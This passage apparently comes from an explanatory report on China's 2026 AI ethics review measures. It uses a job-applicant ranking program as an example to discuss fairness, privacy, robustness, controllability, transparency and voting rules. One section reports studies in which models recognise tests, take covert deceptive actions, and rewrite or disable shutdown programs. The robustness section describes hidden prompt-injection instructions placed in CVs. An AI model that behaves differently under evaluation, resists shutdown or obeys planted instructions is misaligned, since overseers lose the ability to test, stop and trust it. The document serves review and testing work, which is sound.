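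Reviewing projects inside the company still has advantages. Employees understand the system, can see data that the company would not show an outsider, and can step in while the design is still easy to change. Senior managers on the committee can also enforce its decisions. For example, the driverless-van company Neolix set up a safety committee in 2026 under its chief executive, with a veto over updates to its driving algorithms, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *新石器成立安全委员会* (2026). This is a safety body, not an ethics committee, but few engineers would ignore a veto from the chief executive. The arrangement works better for preventing crashes, which hurt the company as well as the victim, than for reviewing a companion app, where a lonely user's growing dependence may be good for business.

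The trial measures require institutions to take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently, but no article specifies what these are, who appoints the members or whether the company may dismiss a member who repeatedly votes no. Members must withdraw if they have a conflict of interest. Employment alone can hardly count as a conflict, since no employee could then sit on the committee, so the rule probably covers closer ties, such as working on the project under review.

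Outside members are more promising because their careers do not depend on the company. But the company can choose them and keep them in a small minority. It can also appoint an executive as chair, as Alibaba and Soul did. The chair leads the meetings and chooses the members who carry out a simplified review, so a chief technology officer who chairs the committee may decide who examines the technology department's own projects. To answer the objection, a company could go beyond the rules by appointing an outsider as chair and giving outsiders half the seats.

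Follow-up reviews give the committee a chance to correct its mistakes, but the same committee conducts them. The 2023 Measures also set penalties for committees and members for fraud, favouritism or neglect of duty. The institution investigates violations first, unless it or its head is under suspicion, in which case a higher authority or the province takes over. Under these rules, a member who merely gives the employer the benefit of every doubt is unlikely to be punished.

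Expert re-examination is the strongest safeguard because the company does not choose the panel and members of the original committee may not take part. It covers only projects on the re-examination list, and Article 26 allows exceptions even for these. The job-ranking program would not qualify for re-examination, so the company's own committee would make the final decision on approval.

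## Judging benefit, fairness and privacy

Three of the six points in Article 15 concern a project's effects on people: human well-being, fairness and justice, and privacy protection. Each is a set of questions with no scores, weights or pass marks, so reviewers must decide what evidence to ask for and how good it has to be.

### Guides that reviewers can use

The measures do not name a handbook for reviewers. Article 4 provides for a future system of AI ethics standards, and Article 34 lets scientific societies write norms for their own fields. Meanwhile, reviewers can draw on several national documents, most of which were written for reference.

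The broadest guidance is a set of guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, released in May 2026 by TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee. World Internet Conference (2026) describes it as a "principle-based and reference technical document" covering development, services and use. The guide to research on AI in medical imaging, published in August, is narrower but more detailed. A similar guide to developing intelligent robots followed on 30 November, for institutions and researchers to consult (People's Daily, *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引*, 2026). A recommended national standard, GB/T 45652—2025, in force since November 2025, sets security requirements for collecting, preprocessing and using training data for generative models, with a separate chapter on fine-tuning.

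A committee that reviews a program for ranking job applicants therefore has to adapt advice written for hospitals and robot makers, though much of it applies well to hiring.

### Human well-being

Reviewers judge whether a project has scientific and social value, whether its aims help people and sustainable development, and whether its risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits. These criteria came last in the 2025 draft and now come first. The change has no stated legal effect, but it is practical because a project with no benefit cannot justify even a small risk, so reviewers who find no benefit can skip the remaining criteria.

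The draft also required the plans for controlling risks and handling emergencies to be scientific, appropriate and workable. Under the final Article 15, reviewers check only whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies. MIIT's explanation keeps the stricter test. Reviewers would do well to follow it, because what matters is the risk that remains after controls.

For the job-ranking program, a reviewer can ask how long recruiters now spend on each CV, how many good applicants they overlook and what the team expects to improve. The reviewer should compare the program with present practice, because a program that overlooks some good applicants may still do better than recruiters do now. In one possible test, the program and the recruiters separately sort the same 500 old applications, and managers judge both shortlists without knowing which is which.

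A promise to "raise efficiency and promote the development of the industry" is superficial because it could be made about nearly any software. Another warning sign is when applicants count the benefits for millions of users but the risks for only one. Reviewers should also distrust impressive test results on synthetic data. The imaging guide forbids researchers to use such data to exaggerate a model's performance or avoid ethics review, according to 科学网's *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究* (2026).

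Article 19 refers to a "risk-benefit ratio", but the measures provide no way to calculate one. Suppose recruiters spend three minutes on each of the company's 40,000 applications a year, so the program could save them up to 2,000 hours. Suppose also that, because of the program, 100 suitable applicants a year miss an interview that a recruiter would have given them. Even with good evidence for both figures, there is no accepted formula for weighing hours of work against lost chances of a job. The company also gets the benefit while the applicants bear the harm, and it can measure the hours much more reliably than the lost interviews.

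Medical ethics committees have the same problem, and they deal with it by taking the questions in order. They first check whether a study can answer its question, because a badly designed experiment exposes patients to risk for nothing. Next, they have the researchers remove any unnecessary risk. Then they weigh the remaining risk against the expected benefit to patients and to knowledge, using the best existing treatment as the baseline. They may also set conditions for stopping the study early.

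An AI committee might similarly let the job-ranking program run for three months without showing its scores to recruiters, so the team can look for mistakes before they cause anyone to miss out on an interview. Chongqing's science and technology bureau already bases its review guide, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), on both the national rules for medical research on people and the 2021 AI ethics norms.

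However, the medical model is limited because patients in a trial normally agree to the risk and can leave, while job applicants may never learn that a program scored their applications. This is a reason to require a larger benefit or a smaller risk when the people affected have not agreed to take part.

Experts commenting on the new guides offer a partial rule of priority. Li Tao of Nankai University interprets the robot guide to mean that human safety comes before technical efficiency when the two conflict (科技日报, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, 2026). Wang Guoyu, a member of the subcommittee that wrote the imaging guide, puts patients' interests first (科技日报, *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, 2026). Putting safety first settles the case of a warehouse robot that could work faster by passing dangerously close to people, but it helps less with the job-ranking program, which doesn't threaten anyone's safety.

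### Fairness in data and design

Under the fairness criterion, reviewers judge whether the standards for selecting training data and the design of the algorithms, models and systems are reasonable. They also check for measures against bias, discrimination and algorithmic exploitation, and for objectivity and inclusiveness in allocating resources, giving access to opportunities and making decisions.

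The draft was more specific about data, calling for "effective measures to enhance data completeness and diversity" in CSET's translation. The final wording is more flexible, which helps a team whose data are narrow for a good reason, such as a hospital building a model only for children's scans. But the word "reasonable" gives the reviewer less to hold the team to. A reviewer can still ask who is missing from the data, who labelled the examples and whether the labels record facts or, as with past hiring decisions, people's opinions.

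The 2025 study by MIIT's research institute, *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*, distinguishes discriminatory decisions about particular groups from discriminatory language in a model's output. The causes it lists include hidden prejudice in training data and models whose workings are hard to explain. A language model used in recruitment may score women lower and also describe a woman as "supportive" where it would call a man with the same record "decisive". A team that tests only the scores will miss the biased language.

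Comparing pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex is a good start, but it only shows whether the model's output changes with the stated sex. A model could pass this test and still penalise a two-year gap in employment, which is more common among mothers. An assurance that the model does not use sex is inadequate for the same reason, so the reviewer also needs results for whole groups of real applicants.

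Under the imaging guide, according to 科技日报, researchers should repeat their tests on different equipment, in different hospitals and with different populations. They should look for bias when they collect and label data and when they train and evaluate models, and they should set numerical indicators of bias and monitor them. The recruitment team could likewise test its program on applications from branches whose data it did not use in training.

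Inclusiveness also covers people who never reach the system. 丁义浩 (2026), in *协同推进全球人工智能伦理治理*, argues that fair access must be real, not just formal, because some poor, elderly and disabled people lack the connection or the skills to use AI. Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, writes in 中国科学报 that the risks of medical AI largely follow existing inequalities, and that the elderly often have no say in the rules. A reviewer could ask whether a blind applicant can complete the online form, since testing the scoring model won't reveal that.

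### When two measures of fairness conflict

Numerical indicators raise a problem that Article 15 does not solve. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a technical job. The company advertised at a college where most students are men, so 60 of the men but only 40 of the women have the necessary training. The team builds two versions of its program.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
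| **Version A: equal error rates** | | |
| Suitable people on the shortlist | 48 | 32 |
| Unsuitable people on the shortlist | 8 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% |
| Suitable people rejected | 20% | 20% |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 20% | 20% |
| **Version B: equal selection rates** | | |
| Suitable people on the shortlist | 44 | 34 |
| Unsuitable people on the shortlist | 6 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
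| Suitable people rejected | 27% | 15% |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 15% | 27% |

Version A makes mistakes equally often for men and women, but a man is more likely than a woman to get an interview. Version B gives men and women the same chance of an interview, but a suitable man is almost twice as likely as a suitable woman to be turned away.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict entirely. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *t* the share of suitable people the program shortlists, and *f* the share of unsuitable people it shortlists. The group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *p*. In version A this is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12, the 12-point gap in the table. The gap disappears only if both groups have the same share of suitable people,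 or if *t* equals *f*, which means the program cannot tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. Even a program that made no errors would select 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

Article 15 has no rule for choosing between the versions of fairness. A lawyer could argue that "objectivity" supports equal error rates and "inclusiveness" supports equal selection rates, but both words appear in the same sentence and neither has priority. Two committees could therefore reach opposite but defensible decisions on the same program.

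The better measure depends on the use. A program that looks for a disease of old age ought to flag more old people, so equal selection rates across age groups would be wrong. In recruitment, managers who underrated women may have decided who was labelled "suitable", and equal error rates would then reproduce their judgement. A sensible committee would ask for both sets of figures, and require the team to choose its measure and give reasons before seeing the results. In this example, the committee might also tell the company to advertise at more colleges.

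### Algorithmic exploitation

The Chinese term is *suanfa yazha*, literally "algorithmic squeezing". Geopolitechs connects it with ride-hailing and food delivery, where software assigns the work, sets the deadlines and calculates the pay.

A delivery platform might allow riders 30 minutes for a trip and fine them for lateness. Riders jump red lights to avoid fines and finish in 26 minutes. The software uses these times to lower its estimate for the trip and cuts the limit to 28 minutes. Riders then have to take more risks to keep up, and their new times lead to another cut. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to endanger riders. A ride-hailing platform can create similar pressure by sending the best fares to drivers who stay online longest and rarely refuse a trip.

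Exploitation differs from discrimination because software can treat all workers identically and still exploit them. "The algorithm applies the same rules to everyone" is therefore a superficial answer, and so is "riders are free to refuse orders" if those who refuse get less work later. The reviewer should ask what the software is designed to maximise, how it updates deadlines and what riders earn per hour, including waiting time. The team can simulate riders who obey every traffic law and measure how many orders they deliver on time. It can also simulate 20 rounds of deadline updates to see whether the deadlines keep getting shorter. A fix might be to calculate deadlines from legal riding speeds and never from riders' fastest times.

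China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already require work-scheduling platforms to protect workers' pay and rest. The ethics review adds a check while engineers are still designing the system. Geopolitechs writes that auditing rules for delivery and ride-hailing now require a human override, but the measures' 37 articles contain no rule specific to those platforms.

### Privacy

Under the new privacy criterion, reviewers judge whether a team takes sufficient measures to protect private data when it collects, stores, processes and uses data, and when it develops new data technologies.

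Much of this repeats the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. The law requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. It limits collection to the minimum necessary and has stricter rules for sensitive data such as medical records. A company must also assess the impact on people before it uses sensitive data or makes automated decisions about them. An ethics committee cannot waive these duties, and its approval does not prove that a project is lawful.

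The criterion still adds to what the law requires. Under the law, the company carries out the impact assessment itself, and no separate panel has to approve it. The ethics review adds that panel. Reviewers can also object to a use that is probably legal. For example, the law allows reasonable use of information that people have made public, but someone who wrote about depression on an open forum may not expect a company to train a companion robot on the post.

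The reference to new data technologies extends the privacy check to the methods researchers develop. For example, researchers might develop a way to identify people by how they walk, using data only from consenting volunteers. Even if they handled that data faultlessly, the method could threaten the privacy of anyone who passes a camera.

This creates some duplication. When MIIT's research institute consulted more than ten leading AI companies, including Huawei and Tencent, the companies asked for better coordination between the rules on personal information, algorithmic fairness and data security. A committee could save work by accepting the legal impact assessment as part of the application and asking only about what the assessment doesn't cover.

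Memorisation is one likely omission for a language model. A model can store pieces of its training text and repeat them to a stranger even if the company keeps the original files secure, so stating that all data are encrypted does not address this risk. To test for it, the job-ranking team can invent 50 applicants with made-up telephone numbers, add their CVs to the training data and then try to get the model to complete the numbers. If it produces even one, real applicants' details may be at risk too.

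A claim that all data are anonymous also needs checking. A CV without a name can still identify someone if only one person left a certain village school in 2009 and later worked for a certain bank. Under the imaging guide, nobody should be able to identify a patient from the processed data or restore the original data. This standard resembles the law's definition of anonymised information and is stricter than replacing names with codes while the hospital keeps the key.

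The guide also calls for letting people withdraw permission to use their data, which is hard to combine with this standard. Once a hospital has truly anonymized a patient's scans, it can no longer find them to delete them. Deleting the scans also would not remove what a trained model had already learned from them. Reviewers can ask when withdrawal stops being possible and whether the consent form makes this clear.

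Privacy can also conflict with fairness. Li interprets the robot guide to mean that developers should collect only the data a function needs. The job-ranking program does not need to know an applicant's sex to score a CV, but the team needs that information to compare results for men and women. If the company deletes it to protect privacy, it also deletes evidence of any discrimination. A workable compromise is to keep the information in a separate file that only the testers can open, and to delete it after a fixed period.

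## Judging controllability, transparency and traceability

The remaining three points in Article 15 concern whether people can control the system, understand it, and later reconstruct what it did. Teams normally apply before they start work, so there may be no trained model to test yet. In that case, reviewers can only judge the team's testing plan and decide which results they want to see before the system goes into use.

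### Robustness

Under the criterion of controllability and trustworthiness, reviewers judge whether the team can ensure that its models and systems are robust. A robust system keeps working properly in open environments, in extreme situations and despite interference. An open environment is one the developers do not control, such as a public road.

The program for ranking job applicants will face all three conditions. Some applicants will send photographs of handwritten CVs or list occupations that did not exist when the team collected its data. If a large factory closes, 5,000 applications may arrive in a day. An applicant may also add an instruction to rank them first, written in white text on a white background. A recruiter would not see the instruction, but a language model would read it and might follow it. To test for this, the team can add hidden instructions to a few hundred old CVs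 and check whether the scores rise.

A test without failures can only put a likely upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the program handles 300 test CVs without a mistake. A program that fails on one CV in 100 would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. The team can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 1%, which allows up to 400 failures a year among the company's 40,000 applications. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so the team would need about 30,000 such tests to show that failures are rarer than one in 10,000.

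The calculation is also valid only if the test cases resemble the real ones, which is least likely in the extreme situations that Article 15 mentions. Engineers usually test for the problems they have thought of. A reviewer can ask for people outside the team to write some of the tests, with the aim of making the program fail.

### Control by users

Reviewers also judge whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the system's basic operation, as Geopolitechs translates the phrase. The measures define neither "users" nor "basic operation". The job-ranking program's users are presumably the recruiters, so the company could meet the criterion without giving applicants any control.

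The 2021 ethics norms explain controllability more broadly, as everyone's right to decide whether to accept an AI service and to leave an interaction or halt a system at any time. An applicant who wants a person to read her CV could cite the norms, although they are only guidance.

Most systems need a stop button, and a team can easily make the mistake of testing it only while the system is idle, which shows only that the button responds. The team should stop a CV-screening program halfway through a batch of 10,000, then check how long it took to halt, whether rejection emails already in the queue still went out, and whether recruiters could carry on by hand. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, needs further checks because it may have started other programs that keep running after it stops. Stopping a robot can itself be dangerous; for example, a care robot that cuts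 its motors while lifting a patient will drop the patient.

Effective intervention also depends on the people responsible for it. The team can show recruiters 200 recommendations, 20 of them deliberately wrong, and count how many of the 20 they correct. If they correct only four, they are rarely using the override function when it is needed. However, recruiters who know about the test will be more careful than usual, and their attention may fade after months of mostly correct recommendations. Li Tao of Nankai University, whom 科技日报 quotes on the new robot guidelines, describes supervision as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that standard, an override function is inadequate if recruiters cannot tell when to use it.

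### Monitoring and emergency plans

The third part of the criterion is whether the team has drawn up plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. The final text does not require the plans to be workable, but a reviewer can ask for a rehearsal. The company might feed a batch of corrupted CVs to a copy of its program without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long they take to notice and switch to reading applications by hand. Records of past alarms are also useful, because operators learn to ignore a system that raises 50 false alarms a week, and a system that has never raised any alarm may have its limits set too high.

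Monitoring misses whatever the team does not measure, and some failures are hard to measure. If the program wrongly rejects a good engineer, the company never learns how good she was, because it only has records of how the people it hired turned out. To find such mistakes, the company would have to interview some low-ranked applicants, which takes time that the program was meant to save.

### Models that behave differently under test

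AI safety researchers worry about loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop it in time. Article 15 does not use the term. The robustness criterion covers outside disturbances, not goals a model picked up in training. The intervention criterion is more relevant, since a model that disables its own stop function clearly fails it.

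Experiments show why reviewers could miss such problems. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a group of people. The experiment showed that many tests are easy to recognise, but not that models act on this ability.

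Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. A reviewer who saw only the 0.4% figure could not tell how much of the improvement would persist in real use.

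A third experiment concerned the stop function itself. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish had models solve a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Several leading models sometimes rewrote or disabled the shutdown program and carried on, even when they were told to allow the shutdown. In some versions, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction, so a committee that saw only one version's result could have reached the wrong conclusion.

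This does not prove that the models wanted to survive. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so a model may treat a shutdown as another obstacle. The user could not rely on the stop function under either explanation.

A one-time review is also weak because approval before training covers a model whose behaviour nobody has seen. Follow-up reviews help, but they may be up to a year apart, and a developer can release several versions in that time. A committee could set conditions that apply between reviews. It could require the team to keep the stop function on a separate machine that the model cannot reach, repeat the shutdown tests with many different instructions for every new version, and compare the model's behaviour in tests with records from real use. The comparison would warn the team if the model is more honest in tests than in real use, which no single test score could show.

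These checks would be excessive for a program that only sorts photographs of machine parts, but they make sense for agents that can run commands on a company's computers and for the base models behind those agents. These models can do damage before they have any customers, so the committee should count the engineers who run them internally as "users". Otherwise the criterion would not apply when developers can most easily correct a mistake.

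### Other Chinese texts on loss of control

Other official and semi-official Chinese texts discuss the problem more openly. The most detailed is the AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. That version raised the possibility that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) single out growing concern over loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Article 15 does not mention loss of control, and the drafters removed abuse from the risk assessment in Article 12.

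The framework also makes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which makes it a useful supplement for a committee that reviews a project in stages. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the framework's stated aim as "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI, nearly the same vocabulary as Article 15. A reviewer could therefore argue that "controllability" in the 2026 Measures covers the dangers that the framework describes. The argument is reasonable, but an applicant could reply that Article 15 lists what controllability involves and does not include unintended goals.

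The ten signatories had time to settle the matter, since the framework appeared about six months before they signed the measures and one of them, the CAC, published it on its own website. Yet their main change to the draft's wording on controllability was to soften what it says about emergencies. They may have thought the criterion had to suit hospitals and small firms as well as the few laboratories that train the most capable models. Highly autonomous decision systems also have a separate entry on the re-examination list, but only for certain uses.

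Despite the omission, MIIT has shown interest in the subject. In 2025, the ministry's research institute listed loss of control as one of five types of ethical risk from AI. At a press conference on 26 August 2026, MIIT promised to monitor AI safety risks, maintain a database of security flaws in AI products and support research on value alignment, as 新京报 reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). Value alignment means making a system's goals match human ones. MIIT said the purpose was to keep AI serving people and under their control. TC260's May 2026 guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications also stress human leadership over AI systems.

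The framework and the guidelines address loss of control but are voluntary, while the relevant criterion in the compulsory review mentions only users and "basic operation". A committee that wants to consider loss of control therefore has good official sources to cite, but no clear rule requires it to do so.

### Transparency

Under the fourth criterion, reviewers judge whether the team reasonably discloses the purpose, operating logic, methods of interaction and potential risks of its algorithms, models and systems. For the job-ranking program, the team could tell applicants that the program ranks CVs to help recruiters choose whom to interview, that it compares each CV with the job description, that applicants can ask for a person to read theirs, and that it may undervalue unusual careers. Telling them only that the company "uses advanced AI to improve recruitment" would leave out these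 details.

The draft required "timely" disclosure, and the final text has "reasonably" instead. The change lets a company withhold trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but it also weakens the case for disclosing newly discovered risks quickly. Neither version specifies who should receive the information. With a hiring program, for example, recruiters need to know when it tends to fail, applicants need to know that it exists, and reviewers need far more technical detail than either.

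Applicants have a stronger claim under the Personal Information Protection Law. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. A reviewer can ask how the company would answer such a demand. That question bears on the second half of the criterion, which is whether the team uses effective technical means to improve explainability.

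### What explanation methods can deliver

One common method is to change parts of the input and watch the output. If a CV's score rises by eight points when the team fills a two-year gap in employment, the gap evidently matters. The method works on any model, but it can mislead when either of two facts alone would produce the same result. If a CV lists two certificates and either is enough for a high score, removing one at a time changes nothing, so the team might conclude that neither matters.

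The team can ask a language model for its reasons, but the answer will be fluent and may be wrong. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer added. In cases where the model used the hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. A hiring model could similarly lower a score because of an applicant's home province and give "limited experience" as the reason.

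Researchers can also trace the calculations inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When it added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, leaving out the process that the tracing revealed. This method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

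None of these methods can give a rejected applicant a complete and reliable explanation of a large model's score. Wei Yiming, the industry expert whom Yao quotes, lists explainable AI among the key technologies that companies and universities still need to develop. The criterion doesn't require a complete explanation, only that a team "enhance" explainability. A committee may accept a colourful chart of important words that it has no way to check.

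A committee can check an explanation by using it to make a prediction. If the explanation is that an applicant scored high mainly because of years of experience, the team can reduce the years on the CV and see whether the score falls by about the expected amount. The team can repeat this for 100 CVs and report how often the predictions were right. The committee can also ask whether a simpler program would do nearly as well. A formula with ten factors may rank applicants slightly less accurately than a language model, but a recruiter can explain every score it produces.

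### Traceability and staff qualifications

For the fifth criterion, reviewers check whether the team keeps logs, or uses similar measures, to record enough information about data, algorithms, models and systems at every stage. The aim is to make the whole chain traceable. The company with the job-ranking program might keep these records:

| Stage | What the company records | What it can find out later |
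|---|---|---|
| Data | Version of the training set, source of each CV, who made the original hiring decision | Whether a low score reflects the habits of one former manager |
| Model | Base model, training settings, test results, date of release | Which version scored a particular applicant |
| System | CV as the program read it, job description, score, any change by a recruiter | Whether the program or a person rejected the applicant |

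To test the logs, a reviewer can pick 20 old decisions at random and ask the team to reproduce each score. This often reveals gaps that a written policy doesn't show. For example, if the company rents its language model over the internet, the supplier may have replaced the model since March, in which case nobody can rerun a decision from that month. The team should also store the logs where the program cannot change them, especially if the program is an agent with access to the company's files.

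Even complete logs may show that version 4 of a system gave an applicant 31 points without showing why, so traceability does not make up for poor explainability. Logs also contain personal data, and the longer a company keeps them, the more data a leak could expose. Article 15 sets no minimum or maximum period for keeping them. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, but a rejected applicant might complain after that.

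The draft required records good enough that, in CSET's translation, "specific stages can be precisely identified and responsible parties determined" when something went wrong. The final text requires only "sufficient" information for traceability and management. The difference matters when several companies contribute to a product. If one firm supplies the base model, another fine-tunes it and a third runs the recruitment website, each may keep good logs of its own work and still blame the other two. A committee can prevent some of this by asking the applicant to name the person responsible for each stage.

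The same criterion covers the qualifications of scientific and technical staff, but the measures refer only to "relevant requirements" without listing any. This is hard to apply to machine-learning engineers, who, unlike surgeons, do not need a licence. A computer science degree is also weak evidence that someone can run a shutdown test or recognise a biased sample. Reviewers will learn more by asking who on the team has done each planned safety test before, and who will do it if that person leaves.

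### The guidelines on intelligent robots

In November 2026, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published voluntary guidelines on developing intelligent robots that make many of these requirements more specific. Robots need special care because their mistakes may be physical and irreversible, whereas a company can sometimes undo a software error, according to Gong Ke, a member of the drafting subcommittee quoted in 科技日报. The industry is also growing fast. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that the revenue of China's larger robotics companies rose 24.5% year on year to 165.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

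The guidelines' control requirements go well beyond "basic operation". Robots must always remain under effective human supervision and authorisation, and people must be able to stop them. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), developers should build in a way for a person to take over and to pause, adjust or end the robot's actions. The guidelines refer to control by humans, not just users, so a nurse or a passer-by might also need a way to stop a hospital robot. People's Daily adds that developers should match the depth of the risk assessment and the design to the potential harm. A robot that carries laundry can therefore have simpler safeguards than one that lifts patients.

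For transparency, every robot needs a conspicuous mark identifying it as a robot. It must not hide its non-human nature or imitate a person in a way that could deceive people. This is much easier to check than whether a company has "reasonably" disclosed a system's operating logic, but it doesn't show how the robot makes decisions.

The guidelines also set rules for robots that interact emotionally with people or keep them company for long periods. Developers must not optimise these robots for longer use or stronger attachment. They must also assess whether users will find it hard to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship. Article 15 has no comparable rule about a system's goals. A reviewer can check the rule on optimisation by reading the formula that the team uses to reward the robot in training. That check may not be enough, because a robot rewarded for "user satisfaction" may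 still learn that lonely people are easiest to satisfy.

Highly autonomous robots that keep learning after their release need a dedicated system of human supervision. The developer has to define which decisions the robot may make alone and which a person must confirm. In a hospital, the robot might choose its own route down a corridor but wait for a nurse's confirmation before it lifts a patient. The robot may do something irreversible on its own if it asks for too few confirmations, but the nurse will start confirming without looking if it asks for too many. The team can test whether the nurse is still checking by having the robot occasionally propose an unsafe lift in a trial with a dummy.

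Learning can also make earlier tests out of date. A robot that learns a quicker way to turn a patient may use a movement the nurses have never seen, and they may not notice in time if it goes wrong. Developers must consider how learning affects supervision, and keep the robot's behaviour within limits that people can supervise and correct. After a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting, they should reassess the risks, keep records and, if necessary, apply for another ethics review.

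Requiring a new assessment after a major change works well for an update that engineers install on a known date. It is harder with a robot that changes a little every day, because each change may be too small to count as major. The developer could repeat the original safety tests every month and compare the results with those from the first approval, not with the previous month's. If the robot now approaches patients twice as fast as it did at approval, it needs a new assessment, even if its speed never rose by more than a few per cent in a month.

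## How the reviewers reach a decision

Article 15 sets no pass marks for its criteria, so the result of a review depends a good deal on who takes part and how many of them must agree.

### Acceptance and choice of procedure

The committee or service centre decides whether to accept an application and tells the applicant. If documents are missing, Article 13 requires the committee or centre to list them all at once. If it accepts the application, it chooses the general, simplified or emergency procedure based on how likely and severe the ethical risks are and how urgent the work is.

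Article 13 sets no deadline for accepting an application, and the 30 days for a decision start only on acceptance. A busy committee could therefore wait a month before accepting an application without breaking any time limit. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, the ethics secretary accepts a proposed change to an approved drug trial within three working days of confirming payment of the 2,000-yuan fee, according to *修正案、复审、发补审查递交*, a set of slides by 董粤 (2025) of the hospital's clinical pharmacology centre. An AI ethics committee could write a similar deadline into its own procedures.

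### The meeting and the vote

The general procedure requires a meeting led by the chair or a deputy the chair designates. At least five members must attend, including people from the different fields in Article 10: AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee may invite outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but they cannot vote. Under the 2023 Measures, the committee can also require the applicant to come and explain the plan.

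The 2026 Measures have no voting rule, so the one in the 2023 Measures applies. In CSET's translation, at least two-thirds of the members present must approve a decision. Because this number is rounded up to a whole vote, the required share is highest when the fewest members allowed are present.

| Members present | Votes needed | Votes that can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
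| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, since the rule counts everyone present. The rule also covers refusals, so a committee of five that splits three to two can neither approve the project nor refuse it. Neither set of measures provides for a deadlock. The chair could call another meeting with more members, or ask the applicant for evidence on the disputed point.

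The result of a vote can depend as much on who attends as on what members think. The ethicist and the discrimination researcher are the only outsiders on the job-ranking company's seven-member committee. If all seven members attend, the five employees can approve the program over both outsiders' objections. If only five attend, including both outsiders, the outsiders can block it. If five attend without the researcher, the four employees can outvote the ethicist. The company could prevent the last case by requiring both outsiders to attend whenever the committee discusses a contested project.

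### Thirty days, with extensions

The committee or centre normally has 30 calendar days to decide after accepting an application. If it accepts one on 15 September, the decision is due by 15 October, even though the National Day holiday takes up a week of that time.

Article 16 allows an "appropriate" extension if a case is complex or the applicant has to supply more material. The reviewers must specify the new time limit, but the article sets no maximum and doesn't prevent a further extension. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a test of a large model may take months to design and run. But a committee that wants neither to approve nor to refuse a manager's favourite project can keep postponing the decision. The applicant cannot treat silence as approval, since the 2023 Measures make it a violation to start without the required approval. A committee could limit itself to one extension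 of 30 days, not counting the time the applicant takes to prepare missing papers.

### Approve, review again or refuse

The English translations disagree about one of the three possible decisions. Geopolitechs lists them as "approval, approval after modification, or disapproval", but the second is almost certainly a mistake. In MIIT's explanation, it is *xiugai hou zaishen*, "review again after modification". CSET's translation of the 2025 draft has the same decision, and Google's machine translation of the final text, posted in b2fxxx's blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), also refers to "further review".

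The difference affects when work can start. Suppose the committee tells the recruitment team to add a test for bias against women. If the decision meant approval after modification, the team could add the test and begin. Under the stricter wording, the team has to submit a revised plan and wait for another decision, and the committee can still refuse.

The 2023 Measures list "approve with modifications" and "review again after modifications" as separate decisions, which lets a committee treat a missing telephone number differently from a missing safety test. The 2026 Measures omit "approve with modifications". Even a trivial correction could therefore require a second meeting, because the simplified procedure covers minor changes only to plans that the committee has already approved. A committee might argue that the option is still available, because MIIT ends its list of decisions with *deng*,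 the ambiguous word from Article 2. The omission may make little difference in practice. 董粤 lists both kinds of modification as separate outcomes at the Beijing hospital, but projects with either outcome go back to the ethics committee.

### Appealing to the same reviewers

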